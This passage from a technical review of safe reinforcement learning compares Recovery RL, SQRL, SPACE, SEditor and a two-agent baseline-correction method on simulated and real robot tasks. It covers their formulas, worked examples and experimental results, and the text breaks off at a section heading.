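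| Single policy with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Task policy with safety critic and recovery policy | 35 | 68% |

Switching to a recovery policy prevented more than a third of the unsafe events, but it was barely better than the penalty, and the difference was well within the variation between sessions. Its advantage over the penalty was clearer in the two simulated tasks, with 220 unsafe events against 281 in one and 358 against 410 in the other. The full method also switches to the recovery policy when the critic is uncertain, which reduced unsafe events further.

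### Which parts Recovery RL depends on

Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time in the Object Extraction task. Performance was much worse without pre-training the safety critic and recovery policy, but stopping their updates once the task began did much less harm. At least in this task, the offline data therefore already contained most of what the safety critic and recovery policy needed to learn.

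On hardware, a recovery policy that is still learning makes its mistakes when the system is already close to danger, so Shithil and Liu kept theirs fixed during online training.

Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 transitions of offline data, compared with 20,000 in the main test, and became significantly worse only below 1,000. If violations made up the same share of the smaller set, it contained only about 18 violations. This result is encouraging for robotics, but it comes from one simulated task without camera images. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not repeat the test on the surgical robot, where they used 6,000 transitions.

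Recovery RL was also less sensitive to its settings than three of the single-policy methods. Over a range of risk thresholds, it kept violations fairly low without losing many successes, while the results of those three methods depended strongly on their penalty weight. Training a real robot with Recovery RL would therefore probably take fewer runs to find settings that work.

### Why violations still happen

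A violation can occur because the safety critic missed the danger or because the recovery policy failed to escape it. To tell these cases apart, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already active when each violation occurred. The two navigation tasks without a maze had almost no violations. In the others, recovery was active at the following share of violations:

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
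|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance on the surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic usually raised an alarm before a violation, but the robot still failed to avoid it. Some of these alarms may have come too late for any action to help, and the table includes these among the failures of recovery. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the same alarm could call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

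On the surgical robot, such a call would not have prevented the violations, because none of them happened while recovery was active. The safety critic was the weak point. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) replaces this kind of critic with a learned model that predicts future events, as discussed below.

An unreliable recovery policy can also be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues combined relabelling with an on-policy algorithm and a fixed recovery controller on simulated walking robots. They replaced the safety critic with a hand-set limit on the robot's height and tilt, so their experiment does not test Recovery RL as a whole. This combination reduced falls during training from about 17,500 to 1,800 on a four-legged robot called Go1, but increased them from about 37,600 to 52,000 on another four-legged robot called Ant.

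When Daneshmand and colleagues replayed recoveries from states that a trained policy had reached, the recovery controller for Go1 succeeded at least 97% of the time, while the one for Ant succeeded 70% to 91%. They describe a feedback cycle in which the task policy keeps entering unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to avoid those states by itself. Their algorithm also trains the task policy to copy recovery actions, but only from successful recoveries. With it, Ant fell about 870 times and learned to walk well in all ten runs. They recommend measuring a recovery controller's success rate before task training begins.

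### Filtering the actions of a single policy

SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues, uses the same kind of safety critic but has no recovery policy. The robot samples several actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold and picks from the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. During training on the target task, a Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards safer actions.

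The filter can choose only among actions that the policy samples. If a policy heading for the vase samples almost only forward movements, the least risky one may be a slower push. A recovery policy can back the robot away instead. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the least risky action typically steadied the robot, but the robot then earned little reward for the rest of the episode.

In SQRL's first phase of training, where failures are acceptable, the robot learns an easier task together with the safety critic. It chooses actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold to find the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then learns the harder task with the filter switched on. SQRL therefore starts the harder task with both a pre-trained policy and a pre-trained safety critic, while Recovery RL usually starts with only the safety part pre-trained.

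Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- **Crossing between lava pits.** The robot could take a narrow bridge or a longer path around the pits. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it went around, and with 0.2 it took the bridge.
- **Faster walking.** A four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time, a third as often as a robot trained without the critic.
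- **Turning a cube in a robot hand.** SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but performed worse than an unconstrained policy because it was too cautious.

These failure rates cover only the second phase. The first phase lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot and a million for the hand, and the robots were free to fail throughout.

When Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with SQRL, they kept SQRL's filter and multiplier but trained its critic on the shared offline data instead of on an easier task. Their result therefore shows that a recovery policy worked better than a filter when both used the same data, but not which complete training procedure is better.

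### Guarantees that Recovery RL lacks

Recovery RL does not guarantee that it will keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit. It protects the robot only if the critic's estimates are correct and the recovery actions reduce the risk. The threshold is not such a limit, because of the discounting described above. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* places the method among those that estimate the probability of danger and may miss some unsafe actions.

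The argument that the task policy will keep improving is also informal. Thananjeyan and colleagues show that standard results for reinforcement learning apply if the altered environment stays the same after pre-training. In practice, it changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy is updated, which can happen within an episode. A push that once led to a retreat may later be allowed, while the task policy's data still includes the old retreat. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work.

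Srinivasan and colleagues did prove a safety theorem for SQRL, under four assumptions:

1. The safety critic's estimates are exactly right for every state and action the robot has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a violation does so with a probability above the threshold.
3. The pre-training data cover all states and actions that come up in the target task.
4. Every state that is not yet a violation offers an action that leads to another such state.

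They say they did not make these assumptions in their experiments. A robot with momentum can easily break the fourth assumption, as happened when the gripper could not stop in time. The third is hard to meet for any robot learning something new.

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a critic to overestimate risk and proves an upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure that holds with high probability at every training iteration. It also shows that this safety limits how fast the policy can improve.

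## Learning from an unsafe baseline and editing its actions

Recovery RL usually trains its task policy from scratch, even when a policy for a similar task already exists. The existing policy may come from human demonstrations or an earlier job, and it may break the new safety limit. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, used such a policy to guide the training of one new policy that respects the limit. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, kept two policies, one that proposes actions and one that changes them.

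### One policy guided by an unsafe baseline

Yang and colleagues call their algorithm SPACE. In each iteration, the new policy acts for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then updates it in three steps:

1. It moves the policy a small step towards higher reward.
2. If the policy is now too far from the baseline, it moves the policy back to the allowed distance.
3. If the expected cost is above the limit, it moves the policy to the nearest one that meets the limit.

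The distance in step 2 is between two policies rather than two actions. In any state, each policy gives every action a probability, and the KL divergence is a standard measure of how much the two sets of probabilities differ. SPACE adds up this divergence over an episode. The new policy can therefore still learn how to push a cup from a baseline that pushes the cup straight through the vase, while step 3 steers the new policy away from the collision.

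The corrections in steps 2 and 3 have the same form as the safety layer's formula. But the safety layer changes a single action, while SPACE changes the network's parameters, which affects the policy's actions in many states. To save computation, SPACE calculates both corrections from the result of step 1 and adds them. One correction can then partly undo the other, so the new policy may slightly violate either limit.

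### How the allowed distance grows

A fixed distance would cause problems. If every policy close to the baseline hits the vase, no policy can satisfy both step 2 and step 3. If the baseline is safe but slow, the new policy can never become much faster. SPACE therefore starts with a small allowed distance and increases it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous iteration:

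new distance = old distance + 10 · (cost − cost limit)²

In a simulated car race, the limit was five uses of the brake per episode, and the allowed distance started at 5. If an update raises the average to six uses, the allowed distance grows to 5 + 10 · 1² = 15. If the average rises to seven, it grows to 5 + 10 · 2² = 45.

Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region around the baseline reach the edge of the set of policies that meet the limit. In practice, they use a factor of 10 because the exact value in the proof takes longer to compute. The proof does not guarantee that the region will ever contain the best policy.

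Adjusting the distance helped most when the baseline was poor. With the adjustment, a simulated four-legged robot running in a circle earned 2.3 times as much reward as it did with a fixed distance. In a task where a point-like robot collected apples, the adjustment made no difference.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The convergence theorem covers a simplified version of the problem. It assumes limits on how steeply the reward changes with the policy's parameters and on how quickly that slope changes. It also assumes that the policies near the baseline and the policies that meet the cost limit form two overlapping, bounded, convex sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two members stays inside it.

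Under these assumptions, SPACE takes at most on the order of 1/ε² iterations to reach a policy where no permitted change would improve the reward by more than ε, as estimated from the local slope. This policy may still be far from the best one.

Neural network policies do not generally form convex sets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about the size of the sets is too strong in practice. The theorem also does not bound the number of constraint violations during training, which they list as a deficiency because the robot still violates constraints while it learns.

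### Results on five control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five simulated tasks, two of which they ran with both a point-like robot and a four-legged one:

| Task | Source of reward | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Number of red apples collected |
| Circle | Moving fast in a wide circle | Leaving a narrower safe zone |
| Traffic grid | High vehicle speeds | Lights that stay red for more than 7 seconds |
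| Traffic bottleneck | Vehicles getting through | Human drivers held at low speed for more than 10 seconds |
| Car racing | Covering the track quickly | Five uses of the brake |

On average, SPACE had a tenth as many violations and 40% more reward than the earlier methods. Most of those methods combined a constrained learning algorithm with a fixed or fading penalty for differing from the baseline. SPACE was the only method that met the limit in every task in the main comparison. In the traffic grid, it ended with less reward than the others, but they broke the limit.

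SPACE's advantage varied across tasks, however. In additional results for the gather and circle tasks, methods with a fading penalty matched or slightly outperformed it. Much of its average advantage therefore comes from the traffic and racing tasks.

The baseline for the race was a policy trained on 20 minutes of driving by a human player, who had to stay in the lane but did not know about the brake limit. This policy earned a reward of only about 5. With this baseline, SPACE reached a reward of 40 with a third as many violations as the best competing method, which used no baseline. SPACE's policy moved closer to the baseline early in training and further away later.

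Yang and colleagues also tried copying the baseline first and then training the copy for reward. In three of the gather and circle experiments, the copied policy hardly improved. They attribute this to its low randomness, which kept it from trying new actions. In the race, it eventually matched SPACE's reward, but it took longer and had more violations.

Learning with a baseline therefore took fewer trials than learning without one, but SPACE still needed many because it is an on-policy method. The training settings imply 6 million steps for the race and 250 million for the four-legged robot in the circle task. At ten actions a second, the race would take about a week of continuous motion and the circle task more than nine months.

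Once training ends, the new policy acts alone. The baseline plays no further part, and no second policy checks the actions.

### Proposing an action and editing it

SEditor, the method of Yu and colleagues, keeps two policies in operation. The baseline policy, which they call the utility maximiser, proposes an action. The safety editor receives the state and the proposal and outputs an edit:

executed action = clip(proposal + 2 · edit)

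Each component of the proposal and the edit lies between −1 and 1, and "clip" limits the result to that range. If the proposed forward speed is 0.9 and the edit is −0.3, the robot moves forward at 0.9 + 2 × (−0.3) = 0.3. The factor of 2 lets the editor change any proposal into any allowed action. For example, an edit of −1 turns a proposal of 1 into −1. An edit of zero leaves the proposal unchanged, which is the right output when the robot is far from danger.

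The two policies have different training objectives:

- **Baseline policy:** maximise the task value of the executed action
- **Safety editor:** minimise lost task value + λ · expected future violations

The task value is the Q function for the task reward, and the lost task value is:

max(0, task value of the proposal − task value of the executed action)

This is called a hinge loss because it is flat at zero on one side and rises in a straight line on the other. If the proposed action has a task value of 10, an edited action worth 8 has a loss of 2, and one worth 11 has a loss of zero. If λ is 5 and the first edit lowers the expected number of future violations from 0.6 to 0.1, the second term falls by 2.5, which outweighs the loss of 2.

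The multiplier λ works as in the Lagrangian methods above, and a second learned Q function estimates future violations. The editor can therefore learn to slow the gripper several steps before a collision becomes unavoidable. The safety layer cannot do this because it predicts only one step ahead.

Both policies learn off-policy from the same stored experience. The baseline's objective is computed on the edited action, so the baseline learns to propose actions that still earn reward after editing. This serves the same purpose as relabelling in Recovery RL, and as in that method, the safety correction policy has to stay in place after training.

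Yu and colleagues expect the split to help for two reasons. Avoiding an obstacle usually requires planning over fewer steps than reaching a distant goal, so the editor may learn faster than a policy that has to do both. The editor also redirects the baseline around obstacles, so the baseline can keep exploring areas that a penalty might have taught it to avoid.

Both policies start untrained, and the method uses no recorded violations, so the robot can meet the limit only later in training. A pre-trained baseline might speed this up, but Yu and colleagues say it could not stay frozen, because the editor changes the outcome of each action the baseline proposes. They left that experiment to future work.

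### SEditor in navigation and racing

Yu and colleagues used 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. A point-like robot or a small car had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, each at two levels of difficulty. The obstacles changed position in every episode. They also used two car races, one with a penalty for leaving the track and one with obstacles on the track.

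The target was at most one violation in 2,000 steps, or two full-length episodes, which is 50 times stricter than the usual Safety Gym limit. To make this achievable, Yu and colleagues gave the navigating robots a finer distance sensor that could detect the shapes of obstacles.

They combined safety and task performance in one score:

score = min(1, target violation rate / actual rate) × (task result / result of an unconstrained policy)

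A method that violates the constraint twice as often as allowed therefore loses half its score. The averages over all 14 tasks were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained off-policy learning (SAC) | 0.03 |
| On-policy Lagrangian method (PPO-Lag) | 0.04 |
| On-policy method with limited policy updates (FOCOPS) | 0.11 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian method with a double-sized policy | 0.67 |
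| SEditor | 1.10 |

SEditor scored much higher than the other methods on 7 of the 12 navigation tasks and on both races, and about the same as the best of them on the rest. One of those methods, the double-sized policy, had about as much network capacity as SEditor's two policies together, so SEditor's advantage came from dividing the work rather than from a larger network. A score can exceed 1 because the unconstrained policy sometimes did worse at the task itself. In one race, for example, it often got lost away from the track.

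In four of the car navigation tasks, SEditor ended with up to 200 times fewer violations than the unconstrained policy and a similar success rate. These results come from late in training, so they exclude the early collisions. Even then, the violation rate sometimes oscillated around the target. Some failures involved momentum or misjudged distances. One robot was going too fast and slid into a moving obstacle, and a car passed a vase but clipped it with a rear tyre.

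Part of SEditor's advantage was faster learning. On the navigation tasks alone, its average score was about 51% higher than the double-sized policy's in the main runs, but only 17% higher after 10 million steps. The double-sized policy soon learned to avoid obstacles, but maps of the robots' routes suggest that it learned the tasks more slowly because it then stayed in a small area, while SEditor found paths between the obstacles.

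Yu and colleagues also ran one navigation task with the original sensor and limit. SEditor's violation rate settled after about 3 million steps, compared with about 10 million for the Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. At ten actions a second, 3 million steps would take three and a half days on a real robot, and most of the violations would happen at the start. All the experiments were in simulation, and none compared SEditor with Recovery RL or SPACE.

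### When the nearest safe action is a poor choice

The safety layer picks the safe action nearest to the proposal, while SEditor's hinge loss favours the safe action that loses the least task value. These can be different actions. Suppose the gripper is pushing the cup past the vase, and an action consists of a forward and a sideways movement. The baseline proposes (0.8, 0), which is straight ahead. Moving sideways takes the gripper clear of the vase, so an action is safe if:

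forward − sideways ≤ 0.4

Suppose also that losing forward speed delays the task much more than drifting sideways does:

lost task value = 9 · (change in forward movement)² + (change in sideways movement)²

Four safe actions then compare as follows:

| Safe action | Forward, sideways | Distance from proposal | Lost task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only slow down | (0.4, 0) | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| Nearest safe action | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.40 |
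| Only move sideways | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Least lost task value | (0.76, 0.36) | 0.36 | 0.144 |

The nearest safe action loses almost three times as much task value as the best safe action. Slowing down and moving sideways are equally far from the proposed action, but slowing down loses nine times as much task value. The nearest safe action would be the best choice only if both directions mattered equally to the task.

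Yu and colleagues found similar cases in their obstacle race. In one frame, the baseline steered left and the editor steered right to avoid an obstacle. The two actions were far apart, but the edit didn't reduce the task value. In another, the car was at the edge of the track, and a slight change in steering reduced the value a lot because the car might miss the next section.

They also replaced the hinge loss with the squared distance between the actions. This made little difference in the navigation tasks but greatly reduced the reward in the races, and in the obstacle race the car hardly improved. When the editor's output replaced the proposal instead of being added to it, performance got worse in navigation but stayed about the same in racing. The size of the edits probably explains both results. In the navigation task they examined, most edits were close to zero, so distance was a good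 stand-in for lost value and adding to the proposal made learning easier. In the obstacle race, the edits were often as large as possible.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, also choose the nearest action, but weight each direction by its importance to the task, like the 9 and 1 in the example. The weights come from the curvature of the task's Q function, meaning how steeply its value falls as the action moves away from the proposal. If the Q function has the simple quadratic form of the example, the weighted method finds exactly the best safe action. For other Q functions, Lin and Xu prove that it does at least as well as the unweighted method if the curvature is strong and changes little between actions, and the correction is large enough. In a simulated drone flight, both methods avoided the obstacles, but the weighted one stayed closer to the planned path.

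Measuring a correction by lost task value requires an accurate Q function for the task. If the Q function overrates an action, the editor may wrongly choose it. Plain distance between actions needs no such estimate and remains common. The two-agent method of Zhang, Yan and colleagues, discussed below, uses squared distance. So does *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which samples 100 or 200 candidate actions and picks the nearest one that its safety critic accepts.

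A baseline that keeps learning can partly make up for a poor measure. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an editor on squared distance and a safety penalty, while the task policy learned from the results of the edited actions. In a simulated driving task, this earned an average return of 19.20, compared with 8.96 when the task policy did not adapt to the editor. On a simulated humanoid, 99.95% of walking episodes were safe, and the return was 97% of an unfiltered policy's. Tests on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics. A frozen baseline cannot adapt this way, so the choice between distance and lost task value probably matters more for it.

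## Deriving a safe policy from a baseline with two agents

SEditor's baseline has to keep learning because the editor changes what each proposal leads to. *Safety Correction from Baseline*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2022, can use a baseline that is already trained and stays fixed. The baseline agent can also learn the task during training, as if there were no safety limit. A second policy, the safe agent, learns to act as much like the baseline agent as the limit allows.

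Once training ends, the safe agent controls the robot alone. SPACE also ends with a single policy, but it learns from both the task reward and the baseline. The safe agent never uses the reward, so everything it learns about the task comes from the baseline's actions. This saves trials when the baseline is good but causes problems when the safe route differs a lot from the baseline's.

### One store of experience for two agents

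During training, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. One of the two agents chooses the robot's actions. Each does so half of the time.
2. The robot stores the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a label for whether the step was safe. Both agents share this store, which is called a replay buffer.
3. The baseline agent learns from the rewards by ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning.
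4. A safety critic learns from the safety labels.
5. The safe agent learns to copy the baseline agent, within the safety limit.

A single trial can therefore train both agents and the critic. If the baseline agent pushes the cup straight into the vase, it learns that the straight path is quick, and the safety critic learns that this path ends in a collision. When the safe agent steers to one side in a later episode, the baseline agent learns what to do from there.

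The arrangement also avoids the main weakness of behaviour cloning, which has no actions to copy in states missing from the recorded data. Because the baseline agent is a working policy, the algorithm can compute its action in any stored state, including states that only the safe agent reached. However, those actions are only as good as the baseline, and a frozen baseline may never have been trained on states outside its usual trajectories.

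Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of baseline:

- a policy that learns at the same time as the safe agent;
- a pre-trained policy, which stays frozen;
- a hand-built controller that involves no learning.

The last two kinds of baseline are possible because the safe agent uses only the baseline's action in each state, which it compares with its own by squared distance. SEditor, by Yu and colleagues, instead uses a loss that measures lost task value. Computing that loss requires a Q function, which a hand-built controller doesn't have. The paper's two experiments cover the first two kinds of baseline.

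### Copying within a limit

The safe agent's problem is:

minimise the average of (safe action − baseline action)², subject to average Q_safe ≥ Γ

The safety critic outputs Q_safe, the expected number of safe steps from a state onwards, with later steps discounted. The limit Γ is therefore a minimum for Q_safe, whereas the critics of Recovery RL and SQRL estimate risk, which has to stay below a threshold.

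A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the problem into two alternating updates. The first adjusts the safe agent to lower this loss, averaged over states from the replay buffer:

loss = (safe action − baseline action)² − λ · Q_safe

The second adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (Γ − average Q_safe))

Suppose the baseline always moves the gripper at speed 1, and moving at speed a gives Q_safe = 10 − a. The loss is then lowest at a = 1 − λ/2:

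| λ | Safe agent's speed | Q_safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

If Γ is 9.5, a safe agent that starts as an exact copy of the baseline is too fast. The multiplier λ then rises to 1, by which time the agent's speed has halved. If the copy had been safe enough from the start, λ would have stayed at zero.

The step size for λ must be chosen carefully. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), whose first author also led the work on the two-agent method, compared five safe learning methods in a toolkit called SafeRL-Kit. The two that used Lagrange multipliers were very sensitive to this step size. Large values could make performance dramatically worse, so the toolkit uses a step size for λ 30 times smaller than the policy's.

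### From a probability to Γ

A probability is easier to choose than a discounted number of safe steps, so Zhang and colleagues start from (1 − δ)-safety, which requires every step to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ (95% when δ = 0.05). They then calculate the Γ that such a policy would reach.

A safe step counts as 1 and an unsafe step as 0, so the expected value of each step is at least 1 − δ. If n steps of the episode remain, their discounted total is at least:

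(1 − δ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − δ)(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

The states in the replay buffer come from all points of an episode. In an episode of T steps, n is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to T. Averaging over these values gives:

Γ = (1 − δ)/(1 − γ) · [1 − γ(1 − γᵀ)/(T(1 − γ))]

For episodes of 50 steps, as in the arm task below, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the first factor is 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, the bracket is 0.821, and Γ is about 7.80. The bracket reduces Γ because states near the end of an episode have few steps left to count. If episodes never ended, the bracket would equal 1 and Γ would be 9.5. At γ = 0.5, only the next few steps carry much weight, so the end of the episode has little effect on Γ, which is 1.86, compared with 1.90 for endless episodes.

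Reaching Γ is necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be (1 − δ)-safe. Suppose γ is 0.5, Γ is 1.90, and the robot is certain to commit one violation, five steps from now. Its Q_safe is 2 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 1.97, which is above Γ, but the policy is not (1 − δ)-safe because that step has no chance of being safe.

### A critic for endless episodes

Whether 7.80 or 9.5 is the right limit depends on how the safety critic learns. Zhang and colleagues print this training target:

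target = safety label + γ · Q_safe(next state, next action)

Algorithms usually drop the second term of the target when an episode ends. *panda-gym* (Gallouédec, Cazin and colleagues, 2021), which describes the simulator used for the arm task, gives targets with a factor that does this. The safety critic's target has no such factor, so the critic learns to add up safe steps as if the episode never ended. The limit for an endless episode is 9.5, but the formula for Γ gives 7.80.

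The lower limit is also looser. If a constant share p of steps is unsafe, an endless episode has Q_safe = (1 − p)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a limit of 7.80 allows p to reach 22% instead of the intended 5%. The size of the error depends on the discount factor and the episode length:

| Steps per episode | γ | Γ from the formula | Limit that matches the critic | Unsafe steps allowed by Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
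| 50 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.90 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.9 | 7.80 | 9.5 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 20.7 | 95 | 79% |
| 500 | 0.9 | 9.33 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.99 | 76.3 | 95 | 24% |

The mismatch barely matters when the discount factor is low, but when it is high and episodes are short, almost any behavior satisfies the limit. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid this by using (1 − δ)/(1 − γ) as the limit.

The safety label also needs checking. In the paper's definition, a label of 1 marks a safe step, but in the description of the experiments it marks a penalised one. If an implementation mixed up the two conventions, the safe agent would learn to seek out violations.

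### A four-legged runner

In the first experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run under a safety limit. With δ = 0.05 and 500 steps per episode, it could take 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. The baseline agent and the safe agent both started untrained, so the count of training steps includes the baseline's own learning. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with three random seeds. The last column converts the training steps to continuous motion at ten actions a second:

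| Method | Return | Training steps | Time on a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent with baseline agent | 898 | 500,000 | 14 hours |
| On-policy rivals | 915 to 944 | 10 million | 11.6 days |
| Off-policy Lagrangian method (SAC-Lagrangian) | 450 | 6 million | 6.9 days |

The safe agent earned 95% to 98% of the on-policy methods' return with a twentieth of their training steps. That would be an excellent tradeoff for a robot whose trials are expensive. But the two agents could reuse old data and the on-policy methods could not, which may explain the difference in training steps. The only off-policy method they were compared with did badly for reasons that have little to do with having a single policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether using two agents helped.

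### Learning from missed targets

The second experiment used a pre-trained baseline that could push a cube to a target. The reward is −1 at every step until the cube arrives, so nearly all early episodes have the same total reward and the algorithm cannot learn which actions are better.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) makes use of failed attempts. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Likewise, a robot arm that should have pushed a cube 20 cm to the right but pushed it 8 cm to the left has produced a good example of pushing a cube 8 cm to the left.

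The method works as follows:

1. The policy and its Q function receive the target position as an input, along with the state.
2. After each episode, the algorithm stores every step with the original target and its reward.
3. It stores the same steps again with a different target, such as the place where the cube ended up, and recalculates the rewards. The cube now reaches its target, so some of the copies have a reward of 0.
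4. The policy and the Q function learn from both sets of records.

Learning has to be off-policy, because the arm was aiming at the original target when it chose the stored actions. Changing the target afterwards is valid because the target affects which actions the arm chooses but not how the cube moves in response to them. For the same reason, a collision with an obstacle is still a collision under the new target, so the records can also train a safety critic.

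Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit of a string and the goal is to match a target string. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of its reach, and lift a box into the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none of them without it. The best results came from storing each step with four or eight extra targets, taken from positions that the object reached later in the same episode.

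Rewards based on the distance between the object and the target failed on every task, with or without HER. One suggested reason is that such rewards penalize clumsy pushes, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. A penalty for collisions could have a similar effect early in training. This is an argument for the two-agent design, in which the baseline can learn from a simple success signal while another policy handles safety.

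HER is still used with other kinds of learning systems. For example, *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) combines it with a rule-based learner.

### Pushing a cube past a block

In the standard pushing task of Gallouédec and colleagues, the arm must push a cube to within 5 cm of a random target. An episode has 50 steps and lasts two seconds. Zhang and colleagues added a movable block that the cube should not touch. They pre-trained the baseline with HER, and the safe agent then learned to curve the baseline's straight path around the block.

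| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Safe agent with pre-trained baseline | about 80% |
| Safety layer | about 50% |
| Rivals that started from a cloned policy | below 30% |

The safety layer predicts only one step ahead, which is often too late for a sliding cube, while the safety critic predicts further ahead. The cloned policies' low results fit what Yang and colleagues found with SPACE, where copies of a baseline sometimes hardly improved because they tried too few new actions. In addition, most of the competing methods learned on-policy, so they could not use HER to learn more from the rare rewards.

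The safe agent could compute the baseline's action in every new state, whereas a cloned policy uses the baseline only at the start. The comparison with methods that started from a cloned policy is probably the best evidence for the safe agent's method, because they also began with knowledge of the task and still did much worse. However, it does not separate the effect of continued copying from that of off-policy learning. Testing an off-policy method that started from the same clone would help to separate them.

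### Did pre-training count?

The training step counts in the arm comparison exclude the baseline's pre-training. In Gallouédec and colleagues' simulator, an off-policy algorithm with HER reached 100% success at pushing a cube without an obstacle after 30,000 steps, which is 600 episodes, or 20 minutes of motion at 25 actions a second. If the baseline learned at a similar rate, including its pre-training would add little to the total.

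For other tasks that have no existing baseline, training one could take more steps than training the safe agent. The same algorithm needed about 600,000 steps to succeed half of the time at sliding a puck, and 1.6 million at lifting a cube to a point in the air. It still could not stack two cubes after 1.6 million steps. Using a baseline therefore saves effort only when a suitable one already exists or can be trained where extra steps matter little, such as in a simulator.

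For the runner, the 500,000 steps include the baseline's training, so the runner is the fairer test of whether two agents need fewer trials in total. However, mixing on-policy and off-policy methods makes the comparison unreliable.

### Why the off-policy rival failed

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) investigates why SAC-Lagrangian exceeds its cost limits and finds that its critic severely underestimates future cost. The policy is trained to choose actions with low estimated cost, so it also favors actions whose estimates are low only by mistake.

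Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 0.3, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. If the policy picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate will be 0.2 three times out of four. Its average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is below the true cost. The critic then uses such estimates as targets for earlier steps, so the error can grow. An estimate just below the limit also lowers the multiplier λ when the true cost may require raising it.

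Wu and colleagues corrected this in a single policy with two changes. They trained several cost critics and used their average plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which gives a higher estimate wherever the critics disagree. They also added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the limit, which reduced the swings in λ. The resulting method, CAL, performed about as well as leading on-policy methods, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. Training can therefore take far fewer samples than on-policy methods need, even without a second policy.

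The safe agent is prone to the same bias. It favours actions with a high estimated number of safe steps, and some of those estimates will be too high. Staying close to the baseline limits its search for such actions, but it favours high estimates more strongly as λ rises.

The SafeRL-Kit comparison gives more direct evidence. It uses a four-legged runner and a cube-pushing arm that closely resemble the two tasks above, and it implements every method off-policy. Its runner commits a violation when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a track 4 metres wide. Each result is an average over five random seeds at the end of training:

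| Method | Runner's return | Runner's unsafe steps | Arm's score | Arm's unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1,382 | 95% | 0.16 | 12.6% |
| Lagrangian | 897 | 27% | 0.77 | 6.3% |
| Safety layer | 936 | 13% | 0.55 | 6.3% |
| Recovery RL | 966 | 15% | 0.89 | 0.7% |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 979 | 1.1% | 0.92 | 3.5% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 966 | 0.6% | 0.96 | 0.2% |

Feasible Actor-Critic, which uses a single policy, did well on both tasks. Even the plain Lagrangian method, which often broke the speed limit, earned about twice the return that SAC-Lagrangian had earned in the two-agent experiment. These results show that comparison with a weak off-policy method made the two-agent method look better than it might have against a stronger one. They do not prove that the two-agent method is worse, since SafeRL-Kit did not include it and the tasks may differ in their details.

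The table also shows that, on the arm task, the policy trained on reward alone scored only 0.16, while the safer methods scored up to 0.96. The obstacle lies on the best path, so it probably gets in the cube's way, and steering around it improves the chance of success. This makes the task a poor test of how much performance a method gives up for safety. The runner is a better test because the robot earned much more reward by breaking the limit.

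The comparison also shows how much results can vary between seeds. For the arm, the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 ± 0.22 for the safety layer and 0.77 ± 0.35 for the Lagrangian method, even with five seeds. The two-agent experiment used only three, so part of the gap between 80% and 50% could be due to chance. The gap to the cloned policies is larger and harder to explain by chance.

### What the cost column measures

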